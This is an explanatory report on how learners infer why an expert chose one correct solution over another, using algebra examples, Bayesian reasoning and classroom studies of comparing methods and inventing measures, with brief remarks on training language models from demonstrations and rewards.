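# Inferring the intentions behind demonstrations when correct but different solutions exist

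## The question, a first example and the terms

People learn many skills by watching someone else use them. A pupil follows a teacher's working on the board, an apprentice watches a carpenter cut a joint, and engineers train some robots and computer programs on recordings of what people did. In each case the learner observes a demonstration, meaning someone else's solution or course of action. Often the demonstration shows the learner how to solve a problem they could not have solved alone. But sometimes the learner already has a correct solution, and the expert demonstrates a different one that is also correct. Correctness can't explain why the expert chose that solution over the learner's, so the question is what the reason was. The expert may have followed a principle worth adopting, responded to some circumstance of that one problem, acted out of habit, or had no particular reason.

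The difficulty arises in different settings. Children watch an adult open a puzzle box in a needlessly roundabout way. People push a robot's arm off a path that would have reached the goal. Developers train a language model on one person's answer to a question that has many good answers. A school equation is one of the simplest examples.

### One equation, solved twice

The equation is 3(x + 1) = 15, which Rittle-Johnson and Star (2009), in *Compared to what?*, use to contrast a conventional method with a shortcut. The conventional method starts by multiplying out the bracket, or "distributing" the 3:

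3x + 3 = 15, so 3x = 12, so x = 4.

The shortcut starts by dividing both sides by 3:

x + 1 = 5, so x = 4.

Suppose a pupil distributes, gets 4, and then watches the teacher divide first. The pupil used every operation in the teacher's solution, including the division by 3, but divided at the end. The question is why the teacher divided first.

The teacher may have divided first because it takes two steps instead of three. Garcia Coppersmith and Star (2022), in *A Complicated Relationship*, also point out that 3 is a factor of 15, so dividing first leaves a whole number. They suggest that someone who divides first may be treating (x + 1) as a single variable, to be solved for before x. The choice may also be habit. They note that people can carry out well-practised standard methods automatically, without paying much attention to the problem. They are referring to distributing, but a teacher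 could just as well have practised dividing first until it became automatic. The teacher may also have picked a method by chance.

These explanations differ in kind, and several could be true of the same teacher. Treating x + 1 as a unit makes the early division possible but doesn't give the teacher a reason to prefer it. A liking for whole numbers doesn't favour dividing here either, because distributing also keeps every number in this equation whole. To explain the choice, the preference has to be something like "take the short route as long as the numbers stay whole".

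The learner must first work out what the teacher did. *Structure-Mapping-Guided Self-Explanation for Learning Mathematical Procedures* (Lee, MacLellan and Weitekamp, 2026) discusses a worked step in which 5² becomes 25. A learner could get 25 by squaring 5, by multiplying 5 by itself, or by squaring −5, a number that appears nowhere in the example. Similarly, the 5 in x + 1 = 5 could come from 15 ÷ 3 or from 15 − 10. The paper separates learning how to compute a result from learning where its inputs come from and when to apply the rule. A pupil who sees that the teacher divided knows the "how", and the remaining difficulty is mostly in learning the "when".

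### Where the explanations part ways

All five explanations fit the demonstrated solution of 3(x + 1) = 15, but they don't all lead to the same steps for 3(x + 1) = 16. A pupil who learned "always divide first" writes x + 1 = 16/3 and then has to subtract 1 from a fraction. A pupil who learned "divide when the numbers stay whole" distributes instead, writing 3x + 3 = 16 and then 3x = 13, so a fraction appears only in the last line, x = 13/3. Both pupils find the correct x, but they learned different rules from the same demonstration.

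However, someone counting steps would divide first in 3(x + 1) = 16, and so would someone who always divides first. Telling them apart takes an equation like 3(x + 1) = 2x + 3, where distributing takes three steps, while dividing first takes four and introduces fractions. Garcia Coppersmith and Star give another problem, 4(x + 2) + 3(x + 2) = 21. Someone who treats x + 2 as a unit can immediately add the two terms to get 7(x + 2) = 21. A habit of dividing first doesn't help here, because no single number multiplies the whole left side.

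| Explanation | 3(x + 1) = 16 | 3(x + 1) = 2x + 3 | 4(x + 2) + 3(x + 2) = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | divide | distribute | add the brackets |
| Short route while numbers stay whole | distribute | distribute | add the brackets |
| Bracket as one unit | divide | unclear | add the brackets |
| Habit of dividing first | divide | divide | unclear |
| Chance | either | either | either |

Some teaching materials teach pupils how to choose between correct methods. Open Up Resources' *Different Options for Solving One Equation*, a lesson for twelve- and thirteen-year-olds, has pupils look at the numbers before choosing a method. In one case, dividing by 100 would leave 0.21 on the right-hand side, while distributing leaves only whole numbers. An equation of this kind is 100(x + 0.05) = 21, which becomes 100x + 5 = 21 after distributing. A pupil who had only seen the teacher divide would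 have no way to guess that the teacher might distribute here.

The same ambiguity arises outside algebra. The survey instructions in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describe a video clip in which someone moves a blue box out of the top-right corner and puts a red circle there. The aim may have been to put that particular circle in the corner, to put red objects there, or to put circles there. The clip fits all three, but a viewer who wants to continue the job with a red square needs to know which was intended.

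### Correcting an error and replacing a working solution

A second pupil, by contrast, forgets to multiply the 1 by 3, writes 3x + 1 = 15 and gets x = 14/3. The same teacher gives the same demonstration. This pupil can easily make sense of it, because 14/3 fails when put back into the original equation and 4 doesn't. The pupil's working must therefore contain a mistake, which the pupil can look for where the two solutions differ. Much of the demonstration can be explained by the correctness test, the stated standard that a solution has to meet.

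The test rules out bad solutions, but for the pupil who had already reached 4, it doesn't explain why the teacher preferred one good solution to another. The philosopher Lipton gives the general reason in *Making a Difference*. Many questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and something that holds equally on both sides can't answer them. His example, borrowed from David Lewis, is Lewis's decision to go to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Wanting to be near good friends was a cause of Lewis going to Monash, but it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because he had good friends at Oxford too. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford sent none. Similarly, correctness can't explain why the teacher divided rather than distributed, because both methods are correct.

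Perhaps the teacher still divides for the sake of correctness, because shorter solutions leave less room for slips. Garcia Coppersmith and Star present this argument and the opposing one, that a familiar routine prevents slips by freeing attention. Either could be a real reason for a preference, but each concerns how often a method succeeds over many problems, and on this problem both solutions are already correct.

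The pupil also has to know that both solutions are correct. Otherwise, the pupil may mistake the demonstration for a correction and drop a sound method. Rittle-Johnson and Star guarded against this by ending their teaching sessions with a scripted lesson that told pupils that any way of solving an equation is fine if the two sides stay equal, but that some ways are better or easier.

Developers meet the same gap when they train a language model by letting it attempt maths problems and rewarding right answers. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) point out in *Prioritizing the Best* that this gives every response that passes the check the same reward, even when the quality of the reasoning differs a lot. A small numerical example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has four attempts at one problem, with scores of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The training method subtracts the group's average from each score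 and divides by the group's spread, which gives both correct attempts the same upward push of 0.91. If one had distributed and the other had divided, this signal would not favour either.

### Intentions, rewards and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes an intention for the future (planning to write a review next week) from acting intentionally and from the intention with which someone acts. This report uses "intention" in the last sense, to mean the aim or principle that led an expert to choose one correct solution over another.

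Donald Davidson's early account, from 1963, splits this into two parts. The person favours actions with some feature, and believes that this action has it. For example, the teacher favours short solutions and believes that dividing first is short. The split is useful because a learner can get either part wrong. A pupil might see that the teacher likes short solutions and still misjudge which solution to the next equation is short. The same encyclopedia entry also discusses idle actions, which people do intentionally but for no particular reason. So "chance" has to stay on the list even when the expert was alert and meant to do exactly what the learner saw.

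Computer scientists usually describe aims with a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or output a number for how much it is wanted. The teacher's reward function might take off 1 point for every step and c points for every line that contains a fraction. On 3(x + 1) = 15, dividing first scores −2 and distributing scores −3. Neither produces a fraction, so dividing first scores higher whatever c is. On 3(x + 1) = 16, dividing first scores −2 − 2c, because both of its lines contain fractions, and distributing scores −3 − c, so distributing scores higher whenever c is greater than 1. A teacher who doesn't mind fractions (c = 0) and a teacher who hates them (c = 2) give the same demonstration on the first equation, so the pupil can't infer c from it. This kind of ambiguity comes up all the time in inverse reinforcement learning, the formal study of inferring reward functions from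 behaviour.

A policy is a rule or probability distribution that determines what an agent does in each situation. "Divide first whenever a number stands in front of a bracket" is a policy, and a pupil can copy it without knowing its purpose. The copied policy works well on exercises that resemble the demonstration, but goes wrong on those where the teacher would have had a reason to do something else.

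A language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next word or part of a word. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes two ways of training it further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model requests paired with example answers and adjust its internal numbers to make those answers more likely. In preference training, they use judgements about which of several answers people like better. Supervised fine-tuning treats an expert's demonstration as the target, word by word, but *RASFT* (2026) notes that in reasoning problems the expert's solution is only one possible path.

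### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule is the standard way to say how far a demonstration should shift belief among rival explanations. Belief in an explanation after seeing the evidence is proportional to belief in it beforehand, multiplied by how well it predicted the evidence:

P(explanation | choice) ∝ P(explanation) × P(choice | explanation).

Suppose the pupil gives a probability of one third to each of three explanations: the teacher always divides first, the teacher divides first only when the numbers stay whole, or the teacher chooses at random, with even odds, whether to divide first. The teacher then divides first in 3(x + 1) = 15. The first two explanations predicted this with certainty and the third gave it a probability of one half, so the pupil's probabilities become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two must stay equal because, in the general form of the rule given in the Stanford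 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses changes only to the extent that one predicted the evidence better than the other.

More demonstrations of the same sort don't help with that. After ten equations in which the right-hand side divides evenly and the teacher divides every time, the coin is down to about one chance in two thousand, and "always" and "only when whole" are still exactly level. One well-chosen equation does more. If the teacher had followed the first demonstration by distributing in 3(x + 1) = 16, "always divide first" would have dropped to zero and "only when the numbers stay whole" would have risen to 0.8, with the coin keeping 0.2. (Zero is too harsh for real teachers, who have off days. A more careful pupil would leave some room for slips.)

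Starting beliefs matter too. Two pupils can agree about what each explanation predicts and still reach different conclusions, because one of them started out believing that teachers mostly act from habit. There may be good grounds for a starting belief, though. If most teachers distribute by routine, a habit of dividing first is rare, so a teacher who divides first is a little more likely to have had a reason.

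### Four questions for any such case

Four questions help in judging whether a learner has found the intention behind a demonstration or has only copied the demonstration.

1. What counted as correct?
2. What could the learner already do?
3. What else could explain the expert's choice?
4. What test would separate grasping the principle from copying?

For the equation, a correct solution reaches x = 4 by steps that keep the two sides equal. The pupil's own solution is what the pupil does or would do without the demonstration. Here it was to distribute, which was correct. The table lists the other explanations.

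To answer the fourth question, the teacher needs at least two equations. The teacher learns very little from setting only 3(x + 1) = 18, because a pupil who copies and a pupil who has understood will both divide. Setting only 3(x + 1) = 16 isn't enough either, because a pupil who distributes may have seen that dividing gives awkward fractions, or may have ignored the demonstration and gone back to the old method. Neither the old method nor plain copying of the new one would lead a pupil to divide in the first equation and distribute in the second, although a pupil choosing at random would do so one time in four. Researchers who run classroom trials with equations like these therefore need several problems, and it helps if they also ask pupils to explain their choices.

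## Students comparing two correct ways to solve an equation

Since 2007, the psychologist Bethany Rittle-Johnson, the education researcher Jon Star and their colleagues have run classroom experiments in which pupils study two correct solutions to the same equation. In several, most pupils could already solve such equations by distributing, and the researchers showed them a shortcut. These pupils were like the one who distributed in 3(x + 1) = 15 and then watched the teacher divide. The researchers wanted to improve procedural flexibility, which means knowing several methods for a problem and choosing the one that suits it.

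### Learning from one worked example

The researchers taught with worked examples, which set out a problem and its solution step by step. John Sweller and Graham Cooper studied these in 1985 as a substitute for having pupils solve algebra problems. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) calls worked examples a very effective way for novices to learn a procedure, citing Sweller and Cooper. It also recommends mixing them with practice problems and asking pupils to explain the steps.

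Explaining matters because a worked example usually leaves out the reasons for its steps. In 1989 Michelene Chi and colleagues found that more successful learners explained how the steps connected to principles of the subject, which psychologists call self-explanation. That finding alone can't show that explaining helps, because better students may just explain more. But Rittle-Johnson and colleagues also cite later work in which explaining helped learners understand the material and apply it to new problems.

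Finding the right explanation is harder than it sounds. Lee and colleagues, whose example of 5² becoming 25 came up earlier, also discuss this step:

3x + 12x + 18/3 − 2⁴ → 15x + 18/3 − 2⁴

The 15 comes from adding 3 and 12. But the line contains two 3s, and a learner who adds 12 to the 3 in the denominator also gets 15. If the next problem has 18/6 instead of 18/3, that learner will write 18x.

Lee and colleagues wrote a program designed to find the intended derivation before the coincidental ones. It treats each line as a tree, with operations at the branching points and numbers at the ends, and pairs up parts of the two lines that play the same role, here the 15x and the 3x. It searches outwards from there, so it reaches the neighbouring 12 before the more distant fraction. It tries other numbers and operations only when the visible ones have failed. It found 3 + 12 after five calculations,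 while a search through the same calculations in random order took a median of 479. The program also found how to get from 4x⁶ to its derivative, 24x⁵, without any rules of calculus, by multiplying 4 by 6 and subtracting 1 from 6.

The full test had 120 changed numbers, and Lee and colleagues had decided the intended derivation for each one beforehand. The program's first successful derivation was the intended one in 104 cases, compared with a median of 32 for random search. Random search is a weak baseline, because pupils presumably don't try calculations at random. A program that tried the visible numbers and operations before any others found the intended derivation first in 62 cases. A simpler version of the program, which used distance to order the numbers but not the operations, also reached 104, with only about a third as many calculations. No pupils took part, so this is still an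 untested hypothesis about how people narrow down explanations.

In Bayesian terms, the program has a strong prior that a new number comes from the part of the previous line that the number replaced. A second example helps resolve the remaining ambiguity. Lee and colleagues gave the program 16 kinds of problem, each with one demonstration and two new instances. Its first guess worked on 28 of the 32 new instances. When they let it use the first new instance to choose among its guesses, it solved the second in all 16 cases.

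However, they told the program which numbers filled which roles. It never had to decide whether a step was worth taking, so it learned how to carry out steps but not when to use them.

### Two solutions side by side

In their first experiment, in 2007, Rittle-Johnson and Star had 70 seventh-graders work through packets of worked examples with a partner over three lessons. They assigned the pairs of partners at random to one of two packets. One packet put two solutions to the same equation next to each other, as the work of two fictional pupils, Mandy and Erica:

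| Mandy | Erica |
|---|---|
| 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 | 5(y + 1) = 3(y + 1) + 8 |
| 5y + 5 = 3y + 3 + 8 | 2(y + 1) = 8 |
| 5y + 5 = 3y + 11 | y + 1 = 4 |
| 2y + 5 = 11 | y = 3 |
| 2y = 6 | |
| y = 3 | |

*How can cognitive science research help improve education?* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2020) reprints this page with its two questions. Pupils had to say why Mandy and Erica got the same answer, and then respond to "Why might you choose to use Erica's way?"

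The other packet had one solution per page. In the sample pages, Mandy's solution comes first, and pupils had to say whether they would use her way on similar problems. The next page shows Erica's method on a different equation, and pupils had to check whether her answer was right.

Pupils who compared solutions gained more in both procedural flexibility and procedural knowledge, meaning success in solving equations. The groups did equally well on conceptual knowledge, which includes knowing when two equations must have the same answer. But that part of the test was unreliable and didn't closely match what pupils were likely to learn from the comparisons, according to Rittle-Johnson, Star and colleagues (2018) in *Comparing Solution Strategies to Promote Algebra Learning and Flexibility*. The researchers also didn't test the pupils again later, so they couldn't tell whether the gains lasted,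 as Star and Rittle-Johnson (2009) acknowledge in *It pays to compare*.

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues use theories of analogy to explain why comparing helped. A pupil who already knows one method can line it up with the new one and infer how the new one works. For example, Mandy subtracts 3y from both sides, which is a familiar step, and Erica subtracts 3(y + 1) from both sides. When the pupil lines up these two steps, y + 1 is in the same position as y, which suggests that a whole bracket can be treated like a single letter.

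A pupil who knows neither method can still learn by "mutual alignment", which means noticing what two unfamiliar examples have in common and then working out why it matters. For instance, the pupil might notice that both solutions involve subtracting from both sides, and ask what the subtraction achieves. This takes more effort than comparing a new method with a familiar one, because the pupil has to understand two new things at once.

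The layout may also have helped in a simpler way, by showing that Mandy and Erica solved the same equation, so the equation couldn't be the reason their solutions differed. A pupil who saw them solve different equations on different pages could easily suppose that each equation called for its own method.

Star and Rittle-Johnson also found that comparing methods improved flexibility among 157 fifth- and sixth-graders who were learning to estimate products such as 37 × 29. Estimation has no single right answer, and a method can be good because it is quick or because it is accurate. Rounding both numbers gives 40 × 30 = 1,200, which most people can work out in their heads. Rounding only the 29 gives 37 × 30 = 1,110, which is harder but closer to the exact answer, 1,073. A pupil who sees an expert round both numbers has some evidence that the expert cared more about speed, but only if the pupil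 knows that a closer estimate was possible.

### What the pupils compared

The pupils in the 2007 experiment might have gained from comparing any two examples. A 2013 meta-analysis by Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn found that comparison improves learning in many subjects, and most laboratory studies of problem solving had people compare different problems with the same solution. To find out whether the kind of comparison mattered, Rittle-Johnson and Star tested three kinds in a 2009 experiment with 162 seventh- and eighth-graders. Every packet contained 12 worked examples, half of them conventional and half using a shortcut, but the examples were paired differently. Some pupils compared two methods on one equation, some compared two types of equation solved by the same method, and some compared two nearly identical equations solved by the same method.

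On the test before the lessons, 68% of the pupils distributed at least once and only 10% ever used a shortcut. All groups scored around 30% on concepts and on knowledge of methods, and they used shortcuts on less than 4% of the equations. The pupils were tested again two weeks after the lessons.

| What pupils compared | Concepts (% correct) | Shortcuts used (% of equations) | Knowledge of methods (% of points) |
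|---|---|---|---|
| Two methods, same equation | 59.7 | 52.0 | 62.1 |
| Two types of equation, same method | 52.3 | 48.3 | 58.2 |
| Two nearly identical equations, same method | 54.6 | 40.0 | 57.2 |

Rittle-Johnson and Star measured the size of these effects with η², the share of the variation in scores that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors. Across the tests given right after the lessons and two weeks later, the kind of comparison had an η² of 0.07 for concepts, and 0.06 each for using shortcuts and knowing about methods. For solving equations correctly it was 0.01, which could easily be due to chance. These effects are modest. By comparison, pupils' concept scores from before the lessons had an η² of 0.18 for their later concept scores. But the lessons took only three days, and all three groups saw the same number of examples of each method.

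The researchers also checked whether some pairs of examples were more alike than others. Undergraduates rated the pairs' similarity on a nine-point scale, averaging 5.3 for pairs with different methods and 5.5 for pairs with different types of equation. So overall similarity can't explain why pupils learned more concepts from the pairs with different methods.

The groups differed most in how many pupils used the shortcut of subtracting a whole bracket from both sides, as Erica does. Among pupils who had compared methods, 69% did this at least once, against 52% of those who had compared types of equation and 38% of those who had compared nearly identical equations. This shortcut was harder to pick up than dividing both sides first, as the teacher does in 3(x + 1) = 15, which about two-thirds of the pupils in each group did at least once.

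### Pupils without a method of their own

Most pupils in those experiments knew one of the two methods beforehand. In another 2009 experiment, Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin taught 236 seventh- and eighth-graders who had little experience of solving equations. Only some of them had tried to use algebra on a test before the lessons. The researchers again had some pupils compare methods while others studied the same examples one at a time.

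Pupils who had already attempted algebra learned more from comparing methods. They solved more equations correctly and used the shortcuts more flexibly. But novices who compared methods did worse than those who studied one example at a time on concepts, solving equations and using methods flexibly. They got through less of the packet and had more trouble carrying out the unfamiliar methods when asked. Novices also learned more from comparing types of equation than from comparing methods. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues suggest that comparing two unfamiliar methods overloaded the novices' working memory.

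The effect of comparing depended on whether the pupil already knew one of the methods on the page. General mathematics achievement didn't change the effect, which suggests that the pupils who had attempted algebra didn't cope better simply because they were stronger at mathematics.

Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2012) tested whether novices should learn one method first and meet the alternative later. They studied 198 eighth-graders, most of whom had had little teaching on equations. This time they slowed the lessons down by cutting the number of problem types, examples and questions, and adding 30 minutes. One group compared methods from the start, another studied examples one at a time, and a third spent the first day on a single method and compared it with alternatives on the second day. Durkin, Rittle-Johnson and Star (2010) had already presented the experiment at a conference, in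 *Immediate Introduction to Multiple Procedures Supports Procedural Flexibility in Equation Solving*.

Novices could cope with comparing methods at this pace. Pupils who compared methods from the start used them more flexibly than pupils who studied one example at a time, regardless of prior knowledge, and they still did so a month later. The two groups did about equally well on concepts and on solving equations. Pupils who practised one method before comparing learned the least of the three groups, although the researchers had expected delayed comparison to suit novices.

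This fits poorly with the idea that a learner does best with a solution of their own to compare with the expert's. Pupils who already knew a method from earlier schooling gained from comparing, but pupils whom the researchers had taught a method the day before did not. One possible reason is that pupils in the delayed group had only the second day to learn the alternatives. Another is that a day of practice gave them the habit of using one method without making them familiar enough with it to learn others by analogy. The researchers say they were aiming for some knowledge of the method, not mastery, and they suspect that other ways of delaying comparison could work.

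### In ordinary classrooms

Researchers ran most of these lessons themselves. To see whether teachers could do the same, the group wrote 141 pairs of worked examples covering a year of algebra. In some pairs one solution was wrong, and in others both were right. One pair of correct solutions shows 4/5 = 24/n solved by finding equivalent fractions and by cross-multiplying. Pupils then try to state a general rule for when each method is better.

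The researchers tested the materials in a year-long trial with 141 randomly assigned teachers. Many dropped out before the school year began, often because they were no longer teaching the course. That left 39 teachers, with 781 pupils, who had the materials and a week's training, and 29 teachers, with 586 pupils, who taught as usual. At the end of the year, pupils whose teachers had the materials did no better in algebra than the others, on either a standardised test or the researchers' own.

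The researchers had asked teachers to use the materials once or twice a week, but on average teachers used them on only 19 of the 180 school days, for a total of 140 minutes. Eighteen per cent didn't report using them at all. When teachers did use them, they often gave the explanations themselves instead of letting pupils explain. The study was therefore a poor test of regular comparison, though a fair one of giving teachers the materials and leaving the rest to them.

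Pupils whose teachers used the materials more got better at solving equations, even after a statistical correction for teachers choosing how much to use them. But they didn't gain in flexibility, the skill that comparing methods had improved most consistently in the short experiments, so it's hard to treat this result as confirming the earlier ones.

The group then revised the materials, tied them to particular textbook lessons and gave teachers more help with planning. *Comparing and Explaining Examples of Multiple Strategies to Promote Algebra Learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Hickendorff and colleagues, 2020) describes a pilot year in which pupils made more progress with teachers who used more of the materials and led better discussions. But these teachers also tended to have pupils who knew more to begin with.

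*Comparing and Discussing Multiple Strategies* (Durkin, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial from 2018–19. In a unit on linear equations, 16 teachers used an average of seven of the nine pairs, spending about 18 minutes on each pair, while 13 other teachers taught as usual. On the test afterwards, the 475 pupils in the first group scored higher than the 359 in the second, mainly because they did better on the flexibility questions. A preliminary analysis, *Effects of Comparing and Discussing Multiple Strategies on Students' Algebra Learning* (Star, Durkin and colleagues, 2020), put the difference at 1.5 questions out of 16, with 0.93 of that coming from the six questions on flexibility.

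This result is more favourable to comparison than the first trial's, but the evidence is weaker in one respect, because the researchers didn't assign schools at random. In the schools with the materials, 17% of pupils received free or cheaper lunches, compared with 35% in the other schools. Durkin and colleagues adjusted for this and for pupils' earlier scores, but they accept that other differences between the schools could have caused the result. They also wrote the questions to match the main points of the lessons, which would favour pupils who had taken them.

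### Recognising a better method and using it

A pupil can know that Erica's way is quicker and still distribute, so Rittle-Johnson and Star measured pupils' use of shortcuts separately from their knowledge of methods. They measured use by counting how often pupils took a shortcut when solving equations. They measured knowledge by asking pupils to solve an equation in several ways, pick out possible first steps, and judge an unusual first step that another pupil had taken.

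The measures of knowledge and use didn't always match. Pupils who had compared types of equation used shortcuts about as often as pupils who had compared methods, but scored slightly lower on knowledge, though the difference could be due to chance. Rittle-Johnson and Star cite earlier work in which tests of knowledge detected flexibility sooner than tests of use. Two weeks after the lessons, pupils who had compared methods still distributed first on a quarter of the equations, although the shortcut was more efficient on all of them.

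Pupils who didn't use the shortcut on those equations may not have noticed it, or they may have preferred the method they were used to. Familiarity can be a good reason to keep using a method if it prevents mistakes. In this experiment, pupils who used shortcuts more often also got more answers right, even after controlling for their earlier scores (the correlation was 0.47 straight after the lessons and 0.39 two weeks later). But more confident pupils may both take more shortcuts and make fewer mistakes, so this doesn't show that a pupil would do better by switching.

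The averages can't show how many pupils recognised the better method and kept their own. To find out, a researcher would have to compare each pupil's opinion of the shortcut on a given equation with the method that pupil used to solve it. A pupil who correctly explains why the teacher divides first, but distributes anyway, has understood the teacher's reason without adopting the preference. The pupil's written working alone would not reveal that understanding.

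The count of shortcuts has the opposite problem too. Because the shortcut was the more efficient choice on all the equations, a pupil who had learned "always take the shortcut" would get a perfect score for flexible use. One of the knowledge questions does better. It shows a pupil going from 5(x + 3) + 6 = 5(x + 3) + 2x straight to 6 = 2x, by subtracting 5(x + 3) from both sides. Pupils then choose which of three other equations, if any, would be a good place to start in the same way:

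- 6(x + 4) + 20 = 8(x + 4)
- 10x = 11(x + 1)
- 15(y + 23) + 40 = 16(y + 30)

The first equation is the right choice because it has the same bracket on both sides. The last one looks similar, but its brackets differ, so subtracting one doesn't remove the other. A pupil who had only learned to subtract brackets could easily choose it by mistake.

Another part of the same question is less useful for telling understanding from copying. Pupils got two points for calling the subtraction "a very good way" to start and one point for calling it acceptable but not very good. A pupil who had only noticed which method the researchers liked could get the full two points.

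### Whether pupils found the reason themselves

The pupils in these experiments had a lot of help working out why one method might be better. In the 2009 packets, the researchers asked what must be true of an equation for the shortcut to be easier. Pupils could tell from the question that ease was what mattered, but had to work out for themselves which equations were easier with the shortcut. The researchers also had each pupil solve a practice problem with a shortcut, and in the scripted lesson at the end, pupils heard some methods described as better or easier than others.

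Pupils who compared methods judged efficiency in 37% of their written explanations, compared with 17% for pupils who compared types of equation and 7% for those who compared nearly identical equations. The last two groups give some idea of what happens with less prompting, because the researchers hadn't steered them towards efficiency. But these pupils also never saw the two methods side by side on the same equation, so their low figures could be due to the questions, the layout or both. Pupils who compared efficiency more often later did better on concepts, but this is again a correlation.

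Rittle-Johnson and colleagues' 2020 review recommends asking pupils specific questions instead of just telling them to compare, then summarizing the main points once they have thought about them. Explaining the point after the comparison can work better than explaining it before. The later classroom materials include a "Big Idea" page for each pair, on which the fictional pupils state what the lesson was meant to teach. This help makes sense for teaching algebra, but it means the trials can't show how often pupils would work out the reason for a preferred solution by themselves.

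The pupils also had no real expert whose intentions they could infer. The researchers attributed the solutions to invented pupils so that the class would feel free to criticise the work. A pupil who wrote that Erica's way was shorter had found an advantage of the method, but hadn't inferred a real person's reason for choosing it.

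## Students inventing a measure before seeing the expert's

The pupils who studied Mandy's and Erica's methods were given both. In another group of experiments, students try to work out their own solution before learning the expert's. By then they have met the difficulties that the expert's solution gets around, which may help them see why it takes the form it does. Most teachers explain a method first and then have students practise it.

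### Measuring how crowded a bus is

Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, gave eighth-graders a worksheet about three companies that send clowns to events by bus. Each company fills all its buses equally tightly, but some companies pack the clowns in more tightly than others. Students had to give each company a single "crowdedness" score, using the same procedure for every company, with a higher score meaning more crowded. The intended answer was density, here the number of clowns divided by the number of bus compartments.

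Other ways of scoring break these rules, as the buses of two of the companies, B and C, show:

| Possible score | B's larger bus | B's smaller bus | C's larger bus | C's smaller bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clowns | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Compartments | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clowns minus compartments | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clowns divided by compartments | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Counting clowns gives company B two different scores, and so does subtracting compartments from clowns. Dividing clowns by compartments gives each company a single score. Dividing compartments by clowns would too, but the less crowded company would then get the higher score. If students had seen only B's larger bus, 9 (counting), 6 (subtracting) and 3 (dividing) would all have been reasonable scores, just as one equation left open several explanations of the teacher's choice.

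Psychologists call examples like these contrasting cases because they appear side by side and differ in the feature the learner should notice. The third company, A, puts one clown in each compartment. One of its buses carries as many clowns as one of C's but has twice as many compartments, so a student who compares the two can see that the size of the bus matters. The researchers also varied details unrelated to density, such as the type of clown.

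### Inventing the formula or hearing it first

In the first experiment, Schwartz and colleagues randomly divided 128 students into two groups. One group read the formula for density and a worked example, then calculated the density for each company. The other group had the same worksheet but no formula, and had to invent a score.

A day later, the researchers asked everyone to redraw the worksheet from memory. They checked whether the two buses in each drawn pair had the same ratio of clowns to compartments, and whether that ratio differed from the other pairs'. The inventors reproduced more of these ratios than the students who had heard the formula first. Both groups remembered about the same amount of irrelevant detail, so the inventors didn't just have a better memory of the page. In the group that had heard the formula first, 19% of students wrote it on their drawings, although it hadn't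 been on the worksheet. Those students reproduced the ratios about as well as the rest of their group, so remembering the formula made little difference to noticing the ratios it described.

Both groups then had three more lessons of the same kind, about popcorn machines, gold and racing cars. The group that heard the formulas first also had a lecture on why ratios matter in physics, which the inventors heard only after their last invention. Three weeks after the teaching ended, the researchers tested transfer, the use of an idea in a new kind of problem. Students had to work out the stiffness of trampolines from how many people stood on each and how far it stretched. Stiffness is also a ratio, but nobody had taught them the formula.

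Schwartz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 students at the same school, with instructors who didn't know what the researchers expected, and gave the trampoline test after a week. The results were similar:

| Average score (%) | First experiment, invented | First experiment, told first | Second experiment, invented | Second experiment, told first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios in the redrawn worksheet | 75.5 | 52.3 | 58.6 | 38.4 |
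| Ratios used for trampolines | 53.5 | 23.0 | 50.9 | 23.3 |
| Word problems on density and speed | 70.1 | 75.2 | 64.8 | 66.4 |

The differences on the word problems could easily be due to chance. Students who had heard the formula first could use it as well as the inventors, but they were less than half as likely to see that the trampolines called for a ratio. A teacher who had set only the word problems would have missed this. In the first experiment, the inventors were already ahead, by 35% to 14%, on a transfer problem about pressure in aerosol cans before anyone had taught them a formula, so their lead didn't all come from the lecture at the end.

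The inventors might only have learned to look for a pattern whenever they saw several examples together. To test this, the researchers gave half the students in the second experiment one trampoline instead of four. The inventors still did better by a similar margin, which suggests that they had learned something about ratios.

The researchers also filmed 24 pairs of students working on the clowns. Pairs inventing a score shifted their attention from one company to another 20 times on average. Pairs who had the formula shifted six times on average and mostly applied the formula to one company at a time. This fits the idea that inventing makes students search for what the cases have in common. But among the inventors, pairs who shifted more didn't remember the ratios better, and the pair who shifted most, 42 times, never found the ratio.

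Because both groups used the same worksheets, the contrasting cases can't explain the difference by themselves. But the inventors both heard the explanation later and had a different task. Schwartz and colleagues suspect that having to find one score for all the companies was important, and that students told only to compare them would have learned less. They didn't test this. They also accept that students who heard the formula first might have remembered the ratios better if a teacher had pointed them out on the worksheet beforehand.

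### What students learn from flawed attempts

In related experiments, researchers choose a problem they expect students to get wrong. The learning scientist Manu Kapur calls this approach productive failure. In a common problem, students decide which of three footballers scores most consistently from year to year, before they have learned to measure variation.

One standard measure is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the scores from their mean. *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving* (Loibl, Tillema and colleagues, 2020) includes a test question in which Petra scores 30, 50, 90 and 70. The mean is 60, the distances from it are 30, 10, 30 and 10, and their average is 20.

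A student might instead add up the changes from one score to the next, which gives 20 + 40 + 20 = 80. But if Petra had got the same scores in the order 30, 50, 70, 90, the total would be 60, even though the scores are just as spread out. Measuring every distance from the mean avoids this problem. Ignoring minus signs also stops the distances above and below the mean from cancelling out, and dividing by the number of scores makes it fair to compare players with careers of different lengths.

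A student who has tried and failed to solve a problem may realise that something is missing without knowing what. Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, tested whether a teacher could show students what they were missing by comparing typical student solutions with the standard one. In some lessons the teacher made this comparison after students had attempted the problem, and in others beforehand.

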